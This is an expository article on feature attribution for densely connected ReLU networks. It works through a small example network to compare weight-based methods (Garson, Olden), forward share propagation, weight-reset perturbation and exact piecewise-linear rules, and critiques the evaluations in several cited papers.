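# Explaining densely connected neural networks by the contributions of their input variables

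## Dense networks and what a contribution is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The dense network, also known as the multilayer perceptron, is the simplest design. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Such a network can learn to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, but training does not produce reasons for the estimates. Katakam notes in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) that in fields such as credit scoring and fraud detection, regulators and other users of the predictions want an explanation for each one.

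Feature attribution is a standard way to explain a network's output. An attribution divides the output for one case among the input variables, and the number assigned to each variable is its contribution. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing contributions. Some use the network's weights or the slope of its function, while others compare the case with a second input or remove inputs and measure how the output changes. These methods often disagree, so it helps to define early what a contribution is and what would make one correct.

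### What a dense layer computes

A unit in a dense layer multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. *Dense layer*, the reference page for the neural network library Keras, gives the operation for a whole layer as output = activation(dot(input, kernel) + bias). The kernel is the table of weights, with one row per input and one column per unit.

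Without activation functions between them, any stack of layers equals one linear model. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, gives a short proof. Suppose a first layer computes XW₁ + b₁ and a second multiplies that by W₂ and adds b₂. Multiplying out gives X(W₁W₂) + (b₁W₂ + b₂), which is again a table of weights applied to the inputs, plus a constant. An activation function between the layers prevents this. The most popular choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A ReLU unit is active when its total is positive, and contributes nothing to the next layer when its total is negative.

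"Dense" has a different meaning in DenseNet, an image-recognition architecture that Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016). Each layer in DenseNet receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so L layers have L(L+1)/2 direct connections. In an ordinary dense network, each layer receives only the output of the layer just before it.

A person cannot understand a dense network of ordinary size simply by reading its weights. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, distinguish two properties that make a model readable, and such a network has neither. A model is simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. It is decomposable if a person can analyze each component, such as a weight, independently of the rest. A linear model with five variables has both properties.

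Katakam trained networks with 20 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 units, and three outputs. By current standards these are tiny: about 112,000 weights. To get from one input to one output, a signal passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and any choice of units will do. The number of routes is therefore

256 · 256 · 128 · 64 = 536,870,912.

A single weight between an input and the first hidden layer lies on more than two million of the routes to each output, so its sign and size mean very little unless we know what the later layers do.

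A dense network's response to a small change in an input is a sum over the paths from that input to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula, in which each path contributes the product of the weights and activation-function slopes along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so one inactive unit closes every path through it. Two loan applicants can therefore have different sets of open paths through the same network, and a weight that matters for one may be irrelevant to the other.

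Standard software computes the sum in one backward pass, without listing any paths. The result is the gradient, which holds one slope per input, but these slopes alone are not enough to serve as the explanation.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, whereas a contribution measures how much of the actual output is due to the input's actual value. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a linear model that has two inputs and weights w = (2, 2).

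| Input | Output | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | −2 + 6 = 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

Both cases have the same output and the same gradient, so the gradient doesn't show that the output is positive because of the first variable in one case and the second in the other.

Slopes and contributions can rank variables in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, and the second is almost ten times the first. But if the person has already put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions, and a rejected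 applicant who asks "why?" may be asking either one.

In the linear model, the contribution of a variable is its weight times its value. This implicitly compares the input with one of all zeros. A contribution always needs such a comparison, and the input used for it is called the reference input (many papers call it the baseline). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include it in their definition of an attribution. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause, and the reference input represents the cause's absence.

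Changing the reference changes the contributions. With (1, 1) as the reference in Landecker's example, the contributions at (3, −1) become 2·(3 − 1) = 4 and 2·(−1 − 1) = −4, instead of 6 and −2. Both pairs are correct for their references. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices as all zeros, the average of the data, or samples drawn from the data. For a loan applicant's income, zero means "compared with having no income" and the average means "compared with a typical applicant". The comparison with the average is usually closer to what the applicant wants to know, but this can't be determined from the network.

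The reference also lets us check the arithmetic. An attribution satisfies completeness if its contributions add up to the output for the case minus the output for the reference. In the example just given, the contributions add up to 4 + (−4) = 0, and the outputs at (3, −1) and (1, 1) are both 4. Other papers call this property "summation to delta" or "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when the output matters as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums, and less pressing when the network only has to pick the top label.

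Gradients can also violate completeness in a way that never happens in linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU unit, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at the reference x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and the single input must be responsible for the whole rise. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero at x = 2.

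The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns a single case. A global explanation describes a model's behavior in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the rejection of a particular loan application as an example of a local question and the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of a global one. Moving between the two is easy for a linear model. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) explains that the coefficients are the global explanation, and each coefficient times the variable's value is the local one. (Ancona and colleagues use "local attribution" for a sensitivity and "global attribution" for a contribution, both for a single case.) Moving between local and global explanations is much harder for a dense network, because it has no coefficients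 that hold for every case.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, and it will serve as the example from here on:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2·h₁ + h₂

The case to explain is (2, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0). The table also shows the two intermediate inputs, in which only one variable differs from the reference.

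| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5 for the case and 0 for the reference, so a complete attribution must divide 5 between x₁ and x₂. How?

Whether x₂ raises or lowers the output depends on the input, so the weights alone don't settle the question, even with only four into the hidden layer and two out of it. Increasing x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂ when those units are active. At (2, 1) both are active and the path through h₁ has the larger weight, so a small increase in x₂ raises the output, which is 5.1 at (2, 1.1). At (0.5, 0.2) h₁ is inactive, so x₂ affects the output only through h₂, and increasing x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output from 0.3 to 0.2.

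Completeness doesn't settle it either. The pairs (5, 0), (4, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) all add up to 5, and so does (100, −95).

In the table, moving x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output if x₂ is 0, and 5 if x₂ is 1. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 adds nothing if x₁ is 0, and 1 if x₁ is 2. One unit of the output appears only when both variables have moved. That unit is an interaction, which means it depends on the two inputs jointly, and nothing in the network assigns it to either. The difficulty is that a method that returns one number per variable has to allocate that unit between them, and much of the disagreement between methods is about how to do this.

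### Three tests of "understandable"

An attribution might make a network understandable in at least three senses, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Its numbers could match what the network computes, let a reader predict what the network will do, or help the people who use them do their work better. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly sort evaluations of explanations into formal measures that involve no people, experiments in which people do simplified tasks such as predicting a model's output, and experiments with real users on real tasks.

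An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. This rules out the most natural check, which is seeing whether the contributions make sense. For example, if a lending network relies on something absurd, a faithful attribution should look absurd too.

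Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and the loss will show on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This approach seems right for contributions, and the small network shows why when we turn to prediction.

Subtracting a variable's contribution from the output doesn't always predict what the network outputs when that variable returns to zero. The output at (2, 1) is 5. With contributions of (4, 1), subtraction correctly predicts 5 − 1 = 4 for (2, 0), but it predicts 5 − 4 = 1 for (0, 1), where the output is 0. Contributions of (5, 0) give the right prediction for (0, 1) but the wrong one for (2, 0). Getting both right would take contributions of 5 and 1, which add up to 6 and break completeness. The variables interact, and one number per variable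 isn't enough to describe that. Ancona and colleagues prove, for the five methods they compare, that the contributions of every subset of inputs match the effect of removing that subset only if the model behaves linearly.

So predictions from contributions will sometimes fail, and experiments are needed to measure how often. The literature uses the term simulatability for how predictable a model's outputs are, here given an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees one input with its output and explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. A fair test subtracts the accuracy the predictor would reach without explanations. For instance, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied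 Explanations* (2026) trains one network to imitate a model with the help of explanations and another without them, and reports the difference in accuracy.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran the counterfactual form on three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor, also a language model, saw a question and the model's answer, then had to predict the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, telling the predictor which sentence had the highest attribution score raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Telling it which word scored highest changed the share by at most about one point in either direction. The figures don't transfer to the dense networks above, which are far smaller and don't work on text. But the same attribution method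 supplied both the sentences and the words, and only the sentences helped prediction.

A weakness of this experiment, and of most tests of this kind, is that an explanation can help the predictor without giving it information about the model. The models' own step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, 24 points for Llama-3. But when the predictor used Llama-3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, and only the rest from information about Llama-3. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives a related warning, that language models used as predictors "can bypass explanations".

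Usefulness takes the most effort to test, because the test needs real users. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, Doshi-Velez and Kim would have doctors diagnose patients with it and compare the result with how much an explanation written by a person helps. Even an explanation that clearly helps may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust the model when the system highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

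An explanation can also match the computation exactly but be unusable. One example would be a complete list of the 536,870,912 path products between one input and one output of Katakam's network.

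## Contributions read from the weights

The oldest attribution methods reduce a network's path products to one number per input. They use only the trained weights, so they don't need data, a reference input or a case to explain. Most date from when networks usually had a single hidden layer.

### Garson's algorithm and Olden's connection weights

Garson published the best-known of these methods in 1991. Let wᵢₕ be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and vₕ the weight from that unit to the output. Dietl, in a thesis on explaining deep networks, gives the algorithm in two steps. The first computes each input's share of each hidden unit:

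qᵢₕ = |wᵢₕ·vₕ| / Σⱼ |wⱼₕ·vₕ|

The second adds up an input's shares over all hidden units and divides by the total for all inputs:

Gᵢ = Σₕ qᵢₕ / Σⱼ Σₕ qⱼₕ

In the example network, x₁ has a weight of 1 into both hidden units, while x₂ has 1 into h₁ and −1 into h₂. The weights from h₁ and h₂ to the output are 2 and 1. Multiplying each input's weight into h₁ by the weight from h₁ to the output gives 2 for both inputs, so each gets half. For h₂ the products are 1 and −1, which have the same absolute value, so each input again gets half. Garson's algorithm therefore gives the inputs 50% each.

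Olden's connection weights keep the signs. The method multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the products, as NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, a page of software documentation, explains:

Oᵢ = Σₕ wᵢₕ·vₕ

This gives 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 for x₁ and 1·2 + (−1)·1 = 1 for x₂. The path from x₂ through h₂ lowers the output, so it cancels part of the contribution through h₁. Garson's algorithm counts the size of both paths toward the importance of x₂, so its percentages can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

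Letting opposing paths cancel is exact if the network has no activation functions. The example then reduces to f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, and Olden's numbers are its coefficients. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes the same point about networks with linear activations. With ReLUs, however, one of two opposing paths may be inactive while the other is active. Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output were 2 instead of 1. Olden's number for x₂ would be 2 − 2 = 0, as if x₂ didn't matter. But at (0.5, 0.2), where only h₂ is active, raising x₂ by 0.1 would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.4. Garson's 50% is less misleading in that case.

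Neither formula contains the input values, so each gives the same result for every case. Olden's formula gives 1 for x₂, which is the slope at (2, 1), where both units are active, but the slope at (0.5, 0.2) is −1. These are global explanations, and explaining a single case requires something else. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, give the example of two toxic chemicals with similar structures. A chemist would like to know which part of each molecule makes it toxic, but a single ranking for the whole model is the same for both.

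Both methods also depend on units of measurement. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, an equivalent network needs an income weight 1,000 times as large, so income looks more important. Putting all inputs on a common scale before training reduces this problem.

Another oddity of Garson's formula is that the outgoing weight vₕ cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of qᵢₕ. A hidden unit with almost no effect on the output therefore counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the resulting shorter formula. Other papers, including *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, keep the outgoing weight by computing the shares from the incoming weights alone and then multiplying them by |vₕ|.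 This version can give different percentages for networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias into a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged but halves that unit's influence on the percentages.

Depth also limits these methods. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* restricts Garson's method to networks with one hidden layer and one output, and Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues (2020), in *PLAY*, reject all weight-based methods for deep networks on similar grounds. Olden's sum can be extended to more layers by multiplying all the weight tables together. Each resulting number is a sum over every path from an input to the output, including paths that inactive units block.

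### A simulation and its reversal

Ecologists were early users of these methods, and a 2003 review in *Ecological Modelling* compared eight ways of measuring importance on a real dataset. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in that dataset, so the comparison couldn't establish which method was accurate. They instead generated data with numeric relationships they had defined, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking.

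The average similarity between the estimated and true rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The other methods identified only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was the method ecologists used most.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, ran a new simulation and got the opposite result, with Garson's algorithm preferable in every sample. According to Dietl, Fischer objected that many earlier comparisons had used linear or nearly linear data. Such data would favor Olden's method, since letting opposing paths cancel is correct when the network behaves linearly. Giam and Olden replied the same year that they could not confirm Fischer's results. They also conceded that neither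 method has a theoretical basis, that the results depend heavily on the biases, and that neither is an "entirely faithful" measure of importance.

This conclusion seems right. A simulation of this kind also tests both whether the network learned the true relationship and whether the method describes the network, so a poor score doesn't show whether the network or the method failed.

Garson's algorithm is still in use. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extended it to two hidden layers in 2020, but warned that it doesn't give the direction of an effect. In 2025, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applied it to a network that estimates the concentrations of two chemicals from two electric currents. In the first three hidden units of one of the paper's models, the two currents have weights of opposite sign, but the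 algorithm discards the signs. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) uses Garson's name for a formula with squared weights and a sign function, which is not the 1991 algorithm.

### Passing shares forward through the layers

The simplest way to make a weight-based method depend on the case is to multiply the weights by the input values. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) does this one layer at a time. In the first layer, input i contributes wᵢₕ·xᵢ to the weighted sum of unit h. The activation function then changes that sum, so Oh multiplies each contribution by the "transformation rate", the unit's output divided by its weighted sum. The next layer's weights combine the results, and the procedure repeats up to the output.

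*Algorithm 1 (NNexplainer) Example*, a supplement to the paper, works through a network with four inputs, two hidden units and no biases. At the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), the contributions are 0.078, 0.005, 0.135 and 0.011, and they add up to the output of 0.229. (The supplement prints the third as 0.315, with two digits swapped.)

For a ReLU unit, the transformation rate is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, which equals the slope. So in a ReLU network without biases, Oh's method computes the gradient times the input, but works forward instead of backward. It is fast, needs no random sampling and always gives the same answer for the same network and case. Oh also claims that with this method "the neural network is no longer a black box".

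The first difficulty for that claim is that the method's formulas don't include biases. In the example network, h₁ has a bias of −1. At (2, 1) both units are active, so if the weighted sum includes the bias, both transformation rates are 1 and the contributions are 6 and 1. They add up to 7, but the output is 5. The missing −2 is the bias of h₁ times its outgoing weight. If we instead leave the bias out of the weighted sum, the rate for h₁ is 2/3 and the contributions are about 4.67 and 0.33. These add up to 5, but only because this choice spreads the effect of the bias over the inputs in proportion to their weighted values. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, found that biases have a non-negligible effect on whether a deep network's predictions are correct, and that attribution methods usually don't account for them.

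The division can also produce very large contributions when the weighted sum is close to zero. Suppose a unit uses the sigmoid activation function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to its weighted sum, the sum is 0.01 and the output is about 0.5025, so the transformation rate is about 50.25. The contributions become roughly 150.75 and −150.25. They add up to the output, but a reader could learn little from them. Oh recommends the method for all types of feedforward networks, which seems too broad.

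Oh's main test used the Boston housing data, where a network predicts the median house price of an area from 13 variables. For one area the network predicted about $29,060, and the contributions added up to that figure. The average number of rooms contributed $71,670, more than twice the prediction, and the ratio of pupils to teachers contributed −$24,980.

These numbers make sense only relative to a reference of all zeros. Oh had scaled the data to run from 0 to 1, so the reference is an imaginary area with the lowest value of every variable. The choice of reference can even change the sign of a contribution. The share of residents that the dataset classes as "lower status" contributed −8.56 by Oh's method. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values from game theory, gave the same variable +2.14 for the same prediction, starting from an average prediction of about 23.18. The signs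 differ probably because this area's value was above the lowest in the data but below the average.

Another of Oh's results counts against the claim. Oh trained a second network to imitate a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The network's outputs had a correlation of about 0.97 with the forest's. For the same area, the number of rooms now had a negative contribution. Oh infers that the forest and the original network use different rules. That may be true, but the contributions describe the imitating network, which could compute nearly the same outputs as the forest in a different way.

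Calling the network transparent on the basis of this method is a considerable overstatement. The method shows the arithmetic behind one prediction, at least when there are no biases, but not how the output would change if several inputs changed. Oh acknowledges that interactions remain unexplored.

### Resetting weights to their untrained values

Training starts from small random weights, and some methods use the difference between these initial weights and the final ones. Dietl describes an early example, Ibrahim's "most squares" (2013), which squares the change in each of an input's first-layer weights, adds up the squares and divides the sum by the total for all inputs. As with Garson's algorithm, the resulting contributions have no signs and are the same for every case.

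Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, use the untrained weights to explain single cases. Their method, XWP (explainable weight perturbation), resets one input's first-layer weights to their untrained values, keeps all other weights as trained, and runs the case through the network again. The contribution is the original output minus the new one:

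Rᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x, with input i's weights reset)

In a classifier, this applies to the output for the target class, and the sign flips for the other classes.

XWP is meant to avoid a weakness of methods that blank out parts of an input. An image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and someone has to choose what replaces the pixels. XWP leaves the image unchanged and uses the network's training history as its point of comparison.

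In the example network, suppose x₂'s weights into h₁ and h₂ were 0.1 and 0.3 before training. Resetting them at (2, 1) gives h₁ = 1.1, h₂ = 2.3 and an output of 4.5, so x₂ contributes 0.5. If the untrained weights had been −0.1 and −0.3, the output would be 3.5 and the contribution 1.5. The trained network is the same either way, so the contribution depends partly on random numbers that no longer affect the network's output. If the untrained weights were zero, the contribution would be 1, exactly as when x₂ is set to zero. With small untrained weights, XWP is therefore close to the methods it is supposed to improve on. It also runs the case through a partly untrained network, which could behave as strangely as a trained network does on a damaged image.

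The complementary method, XWPᶜ, resets the weights of every input except one. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou describe it as measuring what an input achieves by itself. But their formula again subtracts the new output from the original, which, taken literally, gives lower scores to inputs that achieve more alone. With untrained weights of zero, x₁ alone produces an output of 4 and x₂ alone produces 0, so the formula gives 5 − 4 = 1 to x₁ and 5 − 0 = 5 to x₂.

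The paper tests both methods on dense networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 400 and 100 units, and 10 outputs. The images come from Typeface MNIST, which has 29,900 pictures of digits in different fonts, and Fashion MNIST, which has 70,000 pictures of clothing. The networks typically reached a test accuracy above 90% within ten passes through the training data.

Two scores measured how much the network relied on the pixels that each method ranked highest. Average Drop is the relative loss of confidence after masking the top 20% of pixels, so higher is better. Deletion AUC is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are removed, most important first, so lower is better. The competing methods included SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the case. They also included Occlusion and RISE, which mask parts of the image,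 and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the output backward through the layers.

| Method | Typeface: Average Drop | Typeface: Deletion AUC | Fashion: Average Drop | Fashion: Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.489 |
| SHAP | **0.357** | **0.095** | 0.633 | 0.491 |
| RISE | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.157 | **0.661** | **0.461** |
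| LRP | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.645 | 0.551 |
| XWP | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.647 | 0.473 |
| XWPᶜ | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.655 | 0.524 |

By both measures, SHAP scored best on the digits and Integrated Gradients scored best on the clothing. XWPᶜ came second in Average Drop on both sets but fifth in Deletion AUC. XWP did better in Deletion AUC, coming third on the digits and second on the clothing, but its Average Drop on the digits was the second worst of the seven methods.

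The table doesn't support Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou's argument that their methods are more stable than the competitors. Integrated Gradients never placed below fourth, while XWP and XWPᶜ each did at least once. Some scores also differ very little, such as 0.357 and 0.352, and the table doesn't give their range over retrained networks.

They also report that their heatmaps, which color each pixel by its contribution, are cleaner than those of other methods. For XWP, this is partly due to the formula. A pixel with the value zero adds nothing to any hidden unit, so resetting its weights changes nothing and its contribution is zero. If the black background is stored as zeros, as is usual for such images, the XWP heatmap will be blank there even if the network uses the absence of ink to tell a 3 from an 8.

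## The exact linear rule for one input

Weight-based methods explain single cases badly because they count paths through inactive units. Running a case through the network shows which units are inactive. If we delete those, the remaining network computes a linear function of the inputs plus a constant.

### Deriving the rule

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight tables W₁, W₂ and W₃, and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. For a given input x, let S₁ be a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit in the first hidden layer and zeros everywhere else, and let S₂ be the same for the second. Multiplying by these masks has the same effect on this input as applying the ReLUs:

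h₁ = S₁(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = S₂(W₂h₁ + b₂)

f(x) = W₃h₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next gives f(x) = A·x + D, where

A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁

D = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) gives this derivation and extends it to any number of layers. Each extra layer adds one mask and one weight table.

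A is the gradient. A small enough change in x doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the masks stay the same and the output changes by A times the change in x. The exceptions are inputs where some unit's total is exactly zero. They lie on borders with no volume, so the rule holds around almost any input.

Here, a linear region is a set of inputs with the same active units, and therefore the same rule. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units, has seven regions by the definition used here but only three by some of the others, because neighboring regions can have the same rule.

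The example network has four regions:

| Active units | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

At (2, 1) both units are active, so A = (3, 1) and D = −2. Olden's connection weights are also 3 and 1, but they are the same for every input, and the table shows that they are correct in only one of the four regions.

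Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives contributions of 6 and 1. This method is called gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as the natural counterpart of multiplying a linear model's coefficients by the values of its variables. Katakam's AGOP-IxG uses the same product but filters the gradient first.

### Who should be charged for the constant?

As with Oh's method, the contributions add up to 7 instead of 5 because they leave out the effect of h₁'s bias. Should the missing −2 be attributed to x₁ or x₂?

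The simplest approach is to keep the constant separate. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) lists the gradient-times-input numbers for each class in a row and adds a column for the constant, so each row adds up to the network's output for that class, apart from rounding errors. This requires turning off dropout, a training technique that disables units at random, because otherwise the rule and the output could come from different sets of units.

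Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, instead assign the constant term to the hidden units. They prove that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of all its inputs and biases, each multiplied by the output's slope with respect to it. In the example, h₁ gets −2. They also prove that an attribution with one number per input can't, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on the region's rule. They reason that a linear rule for two inputs has three parameters, here 3, 1 and −2, which two numbers can't summarize.

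A third option is to divide the constant among the inputs, which the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) says researchers should investigate. But the network doesn't determine the shares. Splitting −2 equally gives contributions of 5 and 0, while splitting it in proportion to 6 and 1 gives about 4.29 and 0.71, and both pairs add up to 5.

It seems best to keep the constant separate, because it matters only when the reference input is in a different region. Suppose the reference were (1.5, 0.5), where both units are active and the output is 3. Multiplying each slope by the matching difference from the reference gives 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, the difference between the outputs, because the constant cancels. At (0, 0), neither unit is active. The −2 reflects the units switching on between (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the rule at (2, 1) doesn't show which input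 switched them on.

Leaving out the constant is riskier. Adding 1,000 to the output bias would change every output but leave the gradient the same. Srinivas and Fleuret note that practical networks also have implicit biases, for example from layers that rescale values using running averages, which are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

### One region is cheap to find, but all of them are not

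A network with N hidden ReLU units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of active units. For Katakam's network, which has 704 such units, this upper limit has 212 digits. Many combinations never occur, but counting the ones that do is still infeasible in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that no algorithm can count them in polynomial time, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is hard.

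Finding the region of a single case takes one run of the network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for the number of multiplications needed to find the active units and compute the rule. For Katakam's network, the total is about 2.35 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Their method, OpenBox, goes through the training cases one by one and stores a region's rule and borders whenever a case has a new combination of active units. It stores only the regions that cases occupy, although Barua and colleagues describe it as listing every region. Each border is a linear equation in the inputs, so its coefficients show which inputs would move a case across it. The borders therefore explain why one rule applies to a case and not another, which the slopes can't do.

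Networks use few of the possible combinations. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane, and the points occupied 266 of 4,194,304 possible regions. They trained another network, with 10 hidden units, to tell pictures of coats from pullovers, using constraints that favor weights that are non-negative and mostly zero. A single region contained 98% of the 8,000 training images. This network was almost a linear classifier, and its rule for that region was close to a global explanation.

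This network's main rule correctly classified 89.4% of the images in its region, so it would have scored at least 88% on the whole training set. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, scored 84.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network did well because it set aside the few images that were hard to separate, but these were only 2% of the images, too few to explain the gap. The gap probably comes from differences in training.

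### Re3 and the number of rules in use

ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), the method of Barua and colleagues, computes A and D for each case and then groups cases by region. They tested it on five tabular datasets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 253,680 responses to a health survey. Their networks had one hidden layer of 8 units, two of 8 and 4, or three of 16, 8 and 4, so the largest had only 28 hidden units. The table gives the number of regions that training cases occupied. For the largest network, the last column gives the share of test cases in the most common region.

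| Dataset | Inputs | 8 units | 8-4 units | 16-8-4 units | Largest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 26.7% |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 16.7% |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 3.8% |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 5.4% |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 4.4% |

On the spam data, the largest network used 1,981 rules for about 3,680 training emails, or fewer than two emails per rule on average. The test emails occupied 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. When Barua and colleagues trained dense networks on the pixels of handwritten digits, almost every image had its own region. Each rule is still exact, but rules that each cover one case hardly describe the network's general behavior.

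Barua and colleagues present Re3's agreement with SHAP and LIME as support for the method. (LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of a case.) Re3's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.75 to 1 with SHAP's, but the correlation with LIME's fell to 0.48 on the spam data. These correlations don't show whether Re3 is faithful, since the three methods measure different things. Re3 also gave identical explanations in 50 runs with different random seeds, because its formulas contain no random step, while the rankings from SHAP and LIME varied.

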